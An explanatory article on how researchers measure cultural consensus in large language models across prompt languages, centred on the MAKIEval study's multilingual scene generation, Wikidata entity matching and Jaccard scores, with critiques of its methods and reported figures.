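# Measuring cultural consensus in large language models across topics and language regions

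## What cultural consensus means for a language model

Cultural consensus is agreement about what is typical of a culture, such as what people eat for dinner, what they wear, and which songs they know. Researchers have begun to measure it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from huge collections of text. People use the same model in dozens of languages, and its description of a country may depend on the language of the request.

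In a small example from *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model in English for about fifty words on a person from China having dinner, and it wrote about Peking duck and stir-fried vegetables. When they asked in Chinese, it wrote about a Mr Zhang who ordered Peking duck, sweet and sour pork and "fish-fragrant" shredded pork. In Arabic, it wrote about a woman called Anna who ate rice and grilled meat in a restaurant with pictures of Chinese folklore. The English and Chinese texts name four different dishes, and only Peking duck appears in both. The Arabic text has no dishes in common with either.

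Three texts are not enough to conclude that the model knows less about China in Arabic. The Arabic prompt printed in the paper calls the country "Sinu", where Arabic normally has "al-Sin", so the wording may explain part of the gap. A language model also writes its answer piece by piece rather than retrieving a stored one. It usually draws each piece at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability, so the same prompt may yield duck on one run and dumplings on the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected 500 texts from each model for every combination of language, topic and country. A difference between two languages is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two batches of texts in the same language.

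### The language of the question and the country it asks about

The prompt language is the language someone uses to address the model. The cultural context is the country or region the request is about. The two usually match in everyday use, since people probably ask most questions about Korean food in Korean, but an experimenter can set them separately.

A model's scores can differ widely between countries even when the prompt language is the same. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same everyday questions about North and South Korea, all in Korean. GPT-4's scores for the two countries differed by almost 32 percentage points. The gap between Spain and Mexico, with prompts in Spanish, was about 4 points. *BLEnD* also found models answering questions about North Korea as if they were about South Korea.

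*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a test of factual knowledge about different countries, found that models often answered questions about China, India and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, even though the same models scored poorly when the questions were in Chinese or Hindi. A low score in Hindi is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about India. Some experiments add a persona, a stated identity such as the user's nationality, which the model is supposed to take into account whatever language the user writes in.

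Most of these studies use countries as proxies for cultures. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) do so in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, though they call the practice "common yet reductive". It is convenient because surveys, passports and prompts all name countries. But Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue at length in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that region is only one of the attributes that define a group with its own way of life. Ethnicity, religion, age and any combination of these attributes also define such groups, including ones as small as dog lovers in Albuquerque. There are a few large groups and very many small ones, and nearly everyone belongs to at least one of the small ones.

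When Myung and colleagues asked five people from the same place each question, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes on average. A model that always gave the most popular answer would look perfectly stable on a consensus score, but it would leave out the answers of nearly two in five people.

### Who agrees with whom

In this work, "consensus" refers to at least four comparisons, and a result for one does not apply to the others.

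Consensus can mean that one model gives consistent answers across prompt languages. The dinner texts are one case for comparison, and Resck and colleagues give another. In their example, a model is told that its user is British and then asked a question about literature. It answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish, although the British persona should settle the answer in both languages.

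Agreement between models can mean that they do well and badly on the same cultures, which is different from agreeing about what people in those cultures do. *CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models can apply the social norms of 53 countries and regions, and ranks those places by how well each model handled them. When the models wrote free answers, the rankings of any two models correlated at between 0.72 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

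Consensus can mean that a model agrees with human respondents. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats each of 35 models as a survey participant and checks whether its yes-or-no answers match the human majority. The majority serves as the reference because a statement like "Eighty percent of success is showing up" has no answer key. The majority on that statement was narrow, with 12 of 21 people agreeing.

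Finally, consensus can mean agreement between countries as a model portrays them. *The Culture Within* (2026) averages a model's internal numerical state over records for each of 75 countries and measures the distances between the averages. In all three models it examined, countries from the same world region were 72 to 81 per cent as far apart as countries from different regions.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that gives a user from Mexico the typical American answer in every language. Its answers agree perfectly across prompt languages but take no account of the user's country.

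*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared ten language models with survey respondents in ten countries. It used cultural consensus theory, a family of statistical models from anthropology that infers a group's shared answers from the agreement among its members. On attitudes to science and technology, the language models agreed with one another more than the people did, but the models' shared answer matched the people's on fewer than half of the questions.

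A model can also show too much agreement between countries. According to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four frontier models underestimated the differences in norms between societies by more than half. Prompting in the local languages reduced this error only slightly. The human data did not come from nationally representative samples, so it is more certain that the models underestimated the differences than by how much.

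### Agreement and accuracy

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give conflicting answers to most questions. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60 per cent in both languages but fails on different questions. Out of a hundred questions, it gets forty wrong in one language and a different forty wrong in the other, so it is right in both on only twenty, and its answers conflict on the remaining eighty. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages every time has zero accuracy but complete agreement.

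A model can get the same score in two languages while answering different questions correctly. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 58 per cent in each of Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. For any two of those languages, the share of questions it answered correctly in both could be anywhere from 16 to 58 per cent, which is why Mosolova and Seddah analyse the consistency of the answers separately.

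Accuracy is harder to define for many questions about everyday life than for quiz questions, which have right answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) collected answers about food, family and work from speakers of many languages, and told contributors that no answer was objectively correct. What is called accuracy on such questions is how often a model's answers match those of a handful of local people.

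High agreement across prompt languages can reflect either stable knowledge or a stable stereotype. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign of stable knowledge, on the grounds that people describe daily life in their own region consistently from one language to another. However, Myung and colleagues had people review a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers and found that, for West Java in Indonesia, the model often answered food questions of any kind with seblak, one of the region's best-known dishes. A model that did this in every language would get a perfect consistency score. Peking duck, the only dish that the English and Chinese dinners share, could reflect either knowledge or a stereotype.

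Low agreement is no easier to interpret. Someone who asks in Spanish what people eat for breakfast, without naming a country, probably wants an answer about the Spanish-speaking world. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the prompt language is often appropriate when no persona specifies the culture. Even when the prompt names the country, a text in Arabic might reasonably focus on what Arabic speakers notice about China. The model may also lack the knowledge to answer well. Asked for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan, GPT-4 answered "Ruslan Cfrov", but no famous player has that name. Anna's rice and grilled meat could reflect a local perspective or a gap in knowledge, and the overlap score would be the same in both cases.

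### The BLEnD questions

Several of these experiments need questions that make sense everywhere but have different answers in different places. Researchers most readily reuse BLEnD, a set of such questions that Myung and colleagues built for 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. It has separate entries for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria, which are regions within countries, and this reduces the country problem a little.

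At least two native annotators from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions for each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The team removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, then turned the rest into 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They put each country's name into the templates, and native speakers translated the results. Every question about a place outside the United States and Britain exists in both English and a local language, so an experimenter can change the prompt language without changing the cultural context.

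The answers came from people who had spent more than half their lives in the place concerned, with some exceptions for North Korea. Normally five people answered each question, and each could give up to three short answers. If someone did not know, the team discarded the reply and asked another person, until they had five usable replies or more than five people had not known. Local reviewers then removed nonsensical answers, merged variants of the same answer ("go to bed" and "sleep") and counted the votes.

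The team made two tests from this material. In the short-answer form, which has 15,000 questions, the model replies freely and scores a point if its reply matches any annotator's answer, even one that only a single person gave. The multiple-choice form has about 37,600 questions, all in English. The right option is the answer with the most votes in the target country, and the wrong ones are answers that people gave to the same question elsewhere. The team removed questions on which every answer had a single vote, as well as those that did not apply in some country, so this form leans towards matters on which people agree. It also tests whether a model can tell countries apart more than whether it can describe any one of them. The two forms still rank the places similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 between multiple-choice scores and short-answer scores in the local languages.

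On the short-answer questions, the 2024 models tested scored an average of 79 per cent for the United States in English and 12 per cent for Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language than in English when it was a higher-resource language, meaning one with a lot of text on the web, such as Spanish or Chinese. For lower-resource languages such as Amharic, Azerbaijani and Sundanese, they did better in English.

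The human answers give a standard for how alike countries should look. The pairs whose answers shared the most vocabulary were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and Britain, and Spain and Mexico. Northern Nigeria had the least in common with Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea.

Five people are a small sample for a country, and Myung and colleagues concede that the five sometimes came from one locality. Ousidhoum and colleagues have since extended the set to 33 pairings of language and culture, again with five local speakers for each new one. On the new short-answer questions, their reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, averaged just under 60 per cent, ranging from 31 for Morocco in Arabic to 85 for Singapore in English. They scored answers by exact match after standardising spelling and word endings. This is strict, but they reasoned that a croissant and a slice of bread are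 different breakfasts even though they are close in meaning. They left the original 16 places out of their main results because those questions and answers have been public since 2024 and some models may have trained on them.

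## Collecting everyday scenes in thirteen languages and identifying what they mention

Each BLEnD question is about one fact, whereas Zhao and colleagues wanted to know what a model mentions when the prompt leaves the choice open. In their procedure, called MAKIEval, a model writes hundreds of short everyday scenes, such as a person having dinner, in each of thirteen languages. A second model lists the dishes in those scenes, and a program looks up each dish in Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers. Every Wikidata entry has an identifier, or QID, that is the same in all languages. Peking duck is Q404973 in both English and Chinese, so the program can compare Chinese and English texts without translating either.

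### Earlier probes

Older experiments restricted the model's answers much more. For *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2025) used dishes and ingredients from Wikidata to build FMLAMA, a dataset of 33,600 dish entries from 128 countries. They put the dishes into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "[X] is a dish made with [Y]". They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient on a fixed list, without having it write anything. They ranked the ingredients by probability and scored the model by how near the top the correct ones came.

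With English prompts, the best model, Meta's Llama 3, scored 31 out of 100. A baseline that gave the ten most common ingredients for every dish scored 13. Average scores across all the models were highest for Indian and American dishes and lowest for Russian ones. Zhou and colleagues also wrote prompts in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew, but they warn against comparing scores from different subsets of the data, because a longer list of candidate ingredients makes the task harder.

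Wikidata's ingredient lists, which served as the answer key, are also incomplete, and the average dish in FMLAMA has only two ingredients. The entry for frico, an Italian dish, lists cheese, so a model that answers mozzarella loses points under exact-match scoring. Zhou and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o and people who knew each cuisine judge the best model's answers.

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used unfinished English prompts that gave a neighbour's nationality, such as Algerian, and had models complete them with, for example, what the neighbour probably eats for dinner. It collected 100 completions from each of three models for each topic in each of 110 countries and regions. The eight topics included food, clothing, exercise and the statue by the front door. GPT-4 Turbo then extracted the things the completions named.

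Li and colleagues matched phrases to places without an outside database. For the two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, they calculated the probability the model gave to a sentence linking each phrase to each of the 110 places, and assigned the phrase to the places with above-average scores. They could not do this for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. The method can pick up a dish that no database lists, but it can also pick up the model's false associations. Li and colleagues also found differences in tone. When GPT-4 described the clothes of people from African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries, nearly every ending contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture.

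CULTURE-GEN used only English prompts, so it cannot show whether a model describes Algeria differently in Arabic. Extending it to Arabic would have required a way to recognise when phrases in different scripts name the same thing, such as a soup. MAKIEval uses Wikidata for this. In its scenes, the model can also mention several specific things or none. For example, Zhao and colleagues print a Chinese text generated from a prompt about an American reading a favourite book. It describes a man on a sofa with a science fiction novel but never gives the title.

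### The prompts

The scenes cover six topics: food, beverages, clothing, books, music and transportation. Zhao and colleagues chose them because they are concrete and comparable across languages. The thirteen prompt languages are Arabic, English, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and two written forms of Chinese, simplified and traditional. Of the 19 countries and regions, five are matched with English (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Nigeria) and three with Spanish (Spain, Mexico and Argentina). Every other language is matched with one, such as the United Arab Emirates for Arabic. The models wrote about all 19 places in every language.

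Each prompt comes in three forms. The neutral English prompt for food is "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner." The explicit form adds a country after "a person", as in "a person from Spain". The implicit form replaces "a person" with a first name typical of a country, such as Juan for Spain, and has a male and a female version. The neutral form shows which culture a model defaults to when only the prompt's language points to one.

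Fifteen native speakers, at least one for each language, checked the templates for meaning and fluency. Speakers from both Spain and Mexico checked the Spanish. In Turkish, the ending that means "from" changes with the vowels of the country's name, so the Turkish template uses "a citizen of" instead, which works with any name.

Some differences remained. The German book prompt printed in the paper has the wrong ending on "United States", which suggests that inserting a country's name into a correct template could still introduce an error. The Chinese templates also ask for about fifty characters, or roughly thirty words, while the Japanese and Korean ones ask for fifty words. A shorter scene has less room for food, so a model may mention fewer dishes in Chinese even if it knows just as many.

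Zhao and colleagues gave the prompts to seven models, all from 2023 or 2024 and well behind today's best. Two came from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which allows a comparison by size. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 from China, Mistral 7B from France, and Aya Expanse, which the Canadian company Cohere trained for multilingual use. In pilot runs, Mistral often replied in English whatever the prompt language, and Qwen replied in Chinese up to 80 per cent of the time. The team fixed this by adding a line to both models' prompts asking for an answer in the prompt language.

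For the five models they ran themselves, Zhao and colleagues drew each next piece of text at random from the ten most likely candidates, giving extra weight to the most likely of those. Li and colleagues had used fifty candidates and no extra weight. The tighter setting keeps the texts coherent but makes rare dishes even rarer, so 500 texts may contain far fewer distinct dishes than one would expect from that many.

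The paper reports 1,716 prompts and "over 85.8 million" texts. At 500 texts per prompt, 1,716 prompts yield 858,000 texts from each model, or about 6 million from all seven. The reported total, which appears in both the preprint and the published version, is exactly a hundred times the figure for one model, so it probably has a misplaced decimal point. The number of prompts is also a little puzzling. It works out at 22 for each pairing of language and topic, enough for one neutral prompt, 19 explicit ones and two with first names. Using a male and a female name for all 19 places would bring the total to about 16 million texts, still far below 85.8 million. None of the scores depends on the total number of texts.

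Zhao and colleagues also tried Hausa and Yoruba, two major languages of Nigeria. The open models' texts in these languages were often incoherent or unrelated to the prompt, so the team dropped both. Nigeria remains in the study as a cultural context, but of its languages, the prompts use only English. The results therefore apply to languages that models write reasonably well. Agreement with English would probably have been lower in Hausa and Yoruba.

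### From a scene to a list of entities

GPT-4o-mini extracts the cultural entities from each text, meaning the specific things that belong to the topic, and labels each one by type. For food, it labels Kung Pao chicken as a dish, stir-fry as a type of dish, onion as an ingredient and vegetable as a class of ingredients. A separate score uses these labels to measure how specific a model's writing is.

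GPT-4o-mini is also one of the seven models in the study, so it extracts entities from its own texts as well as those of the other six. It might be more accurate on its own texts. Zhao and colleagues report extraction accuracy by language and topic, but not by which model wrote the text.

A program then searches the names and alternative names in Wikidata for each entity, first in the prompt language and then, if nothing matches, in English. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German title, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, lead to the same entry, Q212340.

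Many words match more than one entry. Suppose an English dinner scene includes grilled fish with lemon. GPT-4o-mini returns "lemon" and labels it a specific ingredient. The search finds several entries with that name, including a fruit and a film. To choose between them, the program follows the links from each entry to broader ones: "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of". In a real example from Zhou and colleagues, the veal dish blanquette de veau is a subclass of stew, which is a subclass of dish. The program checks every such chain and keeps an entry if any of them reaches a category that fits the topic. It keeps the fruit because one of its chains reaches food, and rejects the film, whose chains lead to other kinds of film and to works of art. It should match "limón" in a Spanish scene to the same fruit through the fruit's Spanish name. If no sense of a word reaches a suitable category,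 the program discards the word.

This procedure can rule out a wrong sense, but it can't choose between two senses that both fit. For example, a song and the album named after it both fit the music topic. If the procedure links the Thai texts to the song and the German texts to the album, the two languages appear to differ when they don't.

Wikidata's links from entries to broader categories are also uneven. Zhao and colleagues planned to use this hierarchy to decide how specific each entity was, but abandoned the plan because the hierarchy was too inconsistent across languages and cultures. Telling a fruit from a film is easier, since one good path to a broader category is enough. Even so, a dish whose entry has no such links is excluded even when its name matches.

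### How accurate the steps are

In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi check the extraction by hand on 50 sentences for each topic. The F1 scores were between 91 and 95 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the model extracted.

The published version extends the check to all thirteen languages, with F1 scores from 90.4 per cent in Persian to 96.5 in German. GPT-4o-mini rarely missed anything, with recall of about 97 per cent or more in every language. It more often included things that did not belong, and in Persian about one extracted item in six was wrong. In the food scenes it sometimes listed utensils as food. The Wikidata step should remove most of these, since a spoon's chain of links does not lead to food. Each language had only one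 annotator, so we cannot tell how often two native speakers would have disagreed about what to include.

Far more entities were lost at the matching stage, where between 26 and 36 per cent of the extracted items, depending on the topic, had no valid match in Wikidata. The matched items came to 24,042 distinct entities.

| Topic | Items with no match | Distinct names | Distinct entities | Entities divided by names | Published "resolve rate" |
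|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 36% | 7,432 | 2,316 | 31% | 6.9% |
| Books | 33% | 12,710 | 6,978 | 55% | 12.5% |
| Food | 32% | 19,202 | 6,452 | 34% | 9.7% |
| Music | 31% | 9,964 | 6,158 | 62% | 13.8% |
| Beverages | 31% | 3,644 | 1,152 | 32% | 12.6% |
| Transportation | 26% | 2,644 | 986 | 37% | 20.0% |

The last column does not follow from the others. Zhao and colleagues define the resolve rate as the number of distinct entities divided by the number of distinct names, which gives the percentages in the second-to-last column. The published rates in the last column are much lower, and the preprint gives the same rates. Zhao and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign that the program has traced names in many languages to the same thing. But a program that wrongly merged different things would also produce a low rate, so the measure would be ambiguous even with the right numbers.

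Each entity has 2.3 names on average, so many of them probably appeared in only a few of the languages. An entity that appeared in all thirteen could have up to thirteen names, though languages that share an alphabet often share a spelling, as with "pizza".

### What the missing items do to a comparison

Zhao and colleagues found clear signs of invention among the unmatched items, including books, songs and dishes that do not exist. Dropping these is reasonable because they have no real counterpart to match. But a song title that a model makes up in Hindi is unlikely to turn up again in Korean, so dropping it removes a disagreement and makes the two languages look more alike. It also hides a difference in quality, since a model that invents half its songs in one language and none in another may look equally good in both.

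Other unmatched items are real things that Wikidata lacks or does not list under the name the model used. Zhao and colleagues write that gaps and errors in Wikidata are rare in practice and have little effect on their results. Conia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, give some reason to doubt this. They found that fewer than 15 per cent of entries with few Wikipedia readers had a name in Japanese or Chinese. They also had people check the names of 1,000 popular entries for each of ten languages, eight of which are in MAKIEval. The checkers judged 20 per cent of Wikidata's names to be wrong and found that 40 per cent of the valid names were missing. They judged about a third of the Chinese names to be wrong, compared with about a tenth of the English ones.

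These figures probably overstate the problem for MAKIEval. An entry that lacks one valid name may still match on another, and a model is likely to use the most common name. Conia and colleagues also sampled entries of every kind, including footballers, and volunteers may have filled some of the gaps since 2023. The unevenness between languages matters more than the overall rate, because MAKIEval compares languages.

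Gaps in Wikidata can make two languages seem to agree less or more than they do. Suppose a model's English and Chinese texts mention the same ten Chinese dishes, but Wikidata lacks the Chinese names for three of them. The program finds ten dishes in the English texts and seven in the Chinese, so the languages seem to share only seven dishes out of ten. Now suppose the texts share five famous dishes, and each language adds five local ones that the other never mentions. If Wikidata has only the famous dishes, the program finds perfect agreement, although the languages share five dishes out of fifteen.

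Falling back on English names could also favour some languages. It helps when a German or Italian text spells a dish as English does or gives a song its English title, but much less in Thai or Arabic, where the same name usually appears in another script. Some of the agreement between European languages could come from this step rather than from the models.

Zhao and colleagues give the share of unmatched items for each topic but not for each language, so it is hard to tell which of these effects is strongest. One could test for them by repeating the comparison with only the entities that have a Wikidata name in all thirteen languages. That would remove most of the unevenness in names but also leave out many of the local dishes and songs on which the languages are most likely to differ.

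## How much the thirteen languages overlap, by model, topic and region

After the matching step, MAKIEval has a list of Wikidata identifiers for each prompt, covering every distinct dish, song or vehicle that turned up anywhere in the model's 500 texts. Zhao and colleagues compare the lists from two prompt languages with Jaccard similarity: the number of items on both lists, divided by the number of distinct items on the two lists together. If Q_A is the list for language A and Q_B the list for language B, then

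consensus(A, B) = |Q_A ∩ Q_B| / |Q_A ∪ Q_B|

The score is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The seven models' averages range from 0.11 to 0.21.

A score of 0.2 means that two lists of equal length share a third of their items, which is more than one might think. Suppose a model's English and Korean scenes about dinner in Italy each mention 30 foods, and 10 of these appear in both. The two lists together contain 50 distinct foods (10 shared, 20 only in English and 20 only in Korean), so the score is 10/50, or 0.2. In general, two lists of equal length with a score of J share 2J/(1+J) of their items.

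Zhao and colleagues scored all 78 pairs of the thirteen languages, averaging each pair's score over every country in the prompts, not only those where people speak one of the two languages. The score for English and Korean therefore reflects scenes about Iran and Argentina as much as scenes about Britain and South Korea.

The worked example in the published paper does not match its formula. The example has a model write about an American reading a favourite book. The English texts name *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby*, and the German texts name *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. One book out of four appears in both languages, so the score should be 0.25, but the paper gives 0.5. The overlap coefficient would give 0.5, because it divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list. Both the preprint and the published version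 define consensus as Jaccard similarity, so the example is probably a mistake. If the team's program did use the overlap coefficient, a score of 0.2 would mean that two languages share a fifth of the shorter list rather than a third of each list.

### List length and frequency

Jaccard similarity penalises lists of different lengths. If the Korean scenes mention 20 foods and the English scenes mention the same 20 plus 20 more, the score is 20/40, or 0.5. No pair can score higher than the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer.

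MAKIEval's lists range from a handful of entities to more than a hundred, so the highest possible overlap score may be very low for some pairs. Prompting in a country's own language seems to affect list length only modestly, though. Models named an average of 26.5 distinct entities when prompted in the language of the country in question and 23.6 when prompted in another language. Two lists of those lengths could score as high as 0.89.

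The formula also leaves out how often a model mentions each thing. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek in English about an American reading a favourite book, it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. Suppose the remaining text names one other title, and that in a second language the model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* 491 times and nine other titles once each. The languages then share one title out of eleven, for a score of about 0.09, which is lower than any model's average in the study. Yet the two distributions overlap by 98 per cent, because at least 491 of the 500 texts in each language name the same book.

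The score can also be high when few texts match. If both languages name the same two books, the score is a perfect 1, even if one language names the first book in 499 of its 500 texts and the other names it in only one. Only two of the 500 texts could then be paired.

Titles that appear once in 500 texts therefore count as much as the one that appears in nearly all of them. A simple remedy would be to drop anything that appears in fewer than five texts, which would raise the score in the first book example from 0.09 to 1. Adding texts would have a less predictable effect, because it would bring in more rare items, only some of which would match. For this reason, scores from studies that collected different numbers of texts are not comparable.

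### What one language would score against itself

A model rarely produces the same list twice, even in one language. Interpreting a score of 0.2 between Korean and Japanese therefore requires the score between two separate batches of Korean texts.

Suppose each batch of 500 Korean texts contains 40 foods: 20 that appear in every batch and 20 rarer ones that do not appear in the next. Two Korean batches would then share 20 foods out of 60 and score 0.33, so a score of 0.25 between Korean and Japanese would be close to the most agreement one could expect. But if the two Korean batches shared 36 of their 40 foods, they would score 36/44, or 0.82, and 0.25 would indicate a large difference between the languages.

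Zhao and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. Their heat maps, which show scores for every pair of languages, give 1.00 for each language paired with itself, but only because that score compares a list with itself. The team could have estimated the baseline without generating new texts by splitting each batch of 500 in half and comparing the halves.

The nearest substitute is the pair of Chinese prompt languages, simplified and traditional. These are two written forms of one language, though vocabulary differs somewhat between mainland China and Taiwan. They score only 0.23 in food scenes from ChatGPT, which is Zhao and colleagues' name for GPT-4o-mini. The model may generate quite different meals for mainland and Taiwanese readers, or even closely matched prompts may score far below 1. Uneven Wikidata names for the two forms could also lower the score.

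### Averages by model

The table gives each model's average over all topics and languages. The fourth column converts the score into the share of each list that two languages would have in common if their lists were equally long.

| Model | Released | Average consensus | Share of each list in common | Distinct entities per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2024 | 0.210 | 35% | 27.6 |
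| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 2024 | 0.204 | 34% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.201 | 34% | 16.5 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 2024 | 0.184 | 31% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2024 | 0.181 | 31% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2024 | 0.162 | 28% | 13.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2023 | 0.111 | 20% | 34.2 |

These models are now about two to three years old. Their successors may overlap more or less.

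The paper gives the top score as 0.2097 ± 0.0011, where the second number is a variance rather than a margin of error. The standard deviation is its square root, 0.033, which is thirty times as large. Across the seven models, the standard deviations range from about 0.03 to 0.06. They measure how widely the individual scores are spread around the average, not how precisely the average is known. The top three models are within 0.01 of one another, and the published figures do not establish that their order would hold in a second run.

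Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models reach higher consensus, since the three they class as large all score about 0.2, but the evidence is thin. One of the three is GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small model and whose size it has not published. The two Llama models are the closest to a controlled comparison. The larger one scores 0.03 higher, but it is also a later version, so some of the gain may come from changes in training. Scores among the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.11 to 0.18, a wider gap than between the two Llamas.

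Mistral's low score probably reflects its command of the languages more than its picture of the countries. Another MAKIEval measure, cultural specificity, is the share of a model's entities that Wikidata links to the country in the prompt. With Hindi prompts, Mistral's share was zero for 17 of the 19 countries, including Japan and Italy. Averaging such texts with Mistral's German and Spanish ones yields a low score, but that is weak evidence of cultural disagreement.

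The last column of the table shows the average number of distinct entities on a list, which the paper calls diversity. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 36.65 instead of 39.26 for the smaller Llama and 14.62 instead of 16.53 for DeepSeek. It describes DeepSeek's average as the lowest, although Qwen's is lower in the appendix. List length does not explain the consensus ranking with either set of figures. Qwen has the shortest lists and the second-lowest consensus, while the smaller Llama has the longest lists and a middling consensus score.

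### What the shared items are

Two languages can agree on foods that reveal little about the country, because the lists include ingredients and general categories, such as rice, bread and salad, as well as dishes. Even when the prompt named a country, most of the entities the models mentioned had no recorded link to it. ChatGPT's highest specificity score was for English scenes about Japan, where Wikidata linked an average of 21 per cent of the entities to Japan across the six topics. The true share could be higher, because Wikidata does not record a country of origin for everything.

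In ChatGPT's English scenes about Nigeria, about 9 per cent of the entities were Nigerian. The share was 2 per cent in Spanish, about 1 per cent or less in the other languages, and zero in Hindi, Turkish and both forms of Chinese. Any overlap between the Hindi and Turkish scenes therefore can't come from entities that Wikidata records as Nigerian. A model could get a high consensus score without any knowledge of Nigerian food by mentioning rice and chicken in every language.

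Across nearly all countries and models, specificity rose most when the team named the country in an English prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of English in the training data. English lists probably contain more local items than the others, so English would overlap less with every other language. A low score for an English pair may therefore reflect better knowledge in English.

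Differences in specificity can also reduce overlap. Most models used more specific terms in Chinese than in English or Turkish. Wikidata has separate entries for a dish and its main ingredient, so a Chinese text that mentions mapo tofu and an English one that mentions only tofu count as disagreeing.

Some disagreement is to be expected with neutral prompts, which name no country. In ChatGPT's neutral scenes, 11 per cent of the entities in Hindi came from India, compared with 1 per cent in English, and 9 per cent of those in Japanese came from Japan, compared with zero in English. The model apparently used the language as a clue about who was eating. The language should matter much less when the prompt names the country, so a low score is harder to excuse.

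### Topics

The appendix has separate heat maps for each model and topic, 42 in all. Zhao and colleagues discuss only one, ChatGPT's for food, and they give no averages by topic, so the paper doesn't rank topics by consensus.

In its food map, the 78 pairs of languages average 0.185, slightly less than ChatGPT's 0.204 for all six topics. This rough comparison suggests that the languages overlap a little less on food than on the other topics, if the overall figure leaves out the 1.00 that each language scores against itself. If it includes those scores, the comparable food average is 0.248, and the languages overlap more on food than on the other topics. Zhao and colleagues do not specify which method they used.

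Even a full set of topic averages would be hard to compare, because a model has far more items to choose from in some topics than in others. Suppose a model picked 20 items at random in each of two languages. From a pool of 100 vehicles, the two lists would share about four, for a score of 0.11. From a pool of 1,000 books, they would usually share none or one, for a score of about 0.01. Transport would appear to have ten times the consensus of books, even though neither pair of lists reflected a shared picture of the country. The Jaccard score does not correct for this, though some later studies use a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

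### Regions

Zhao and colleagues report that the European languages overlap more than other pairs do in every model. For ChatGPT's food scenes they also point to Japanese and Korean. Grouping the scores in the food map by language region gives these averages:

| Prompt languages | Pairs | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Italian and Spanish | 6 | 0.25 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Arabic, Persian and Turkish | 3 | 0.21 | 0.19–0.24 |
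| Japanese, Korean and the two forms of Chinese | 6 | 0.20 | 0.16–0.27 |
| All other pairs | 63 | 0.18 | 0.11–0.23 |

If the lists were of equal length, the European average of 0.25 would mean that two languages share 40 per cent of their foods, compared with about 30 per cent for pairs from different regions. The difference is noticeable but not large. The highest score is 0.29, for English and German, and the lowest is 0.11, for traditional Chinese paired with either Hindi or Italian.

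Japanese and Korean have the second-highest overlap, at 0.27, but they don't form a close group with Chinese. Japanese overlaps less with simplified Chinese (0.20) and traditional Chinese (0.16) than with German (0.23) and English (0.22). German overlaps more with Japanese than English does with Spanish. Turkish scores 0.19 with each of Arabic, Persian and Spanish.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that neighbouring communities have "shared perspectives on their own countries and those abroad". People in a region write similar things in food blogs, reviews and discussions, and models learn from these texts. This explanation fits the results for the European languages, Japanese with Korean, and Arabic with Persian, but not those for Japanese with Chinese or Turkish with its neighbours. The team did not test this hypothesis against other explanations.

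A shared alphabet is another possible explanation. English, German, Italian and Spanish all use Latin letters, which makes it easier for the matching program to link a word to the same entry. Turkish also uses Latin letters, but its average with the four European languages is 0.175, almost the same as its average with the eight languages written in other scripts (0.174). Turkish is an imperfect test because it respells many foreign words. But Japanese and Korean have the second-highest score on the map despite using different scripts, so a shared alphabet alone doesn't produce the pattern.

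Shared spellings could still raise the overlap for some pairs, since the program falls back on English names. That may contribute to the 0.29 for English and German, but it is unlikely to help Japanese and Korean much. Borrowed words may also partly explain why Japanese is closer to English and German than to Chinese. Japanese has taken many food words from European languages, often together with the foods, and such words tend to have an exact equivalent in English or German.

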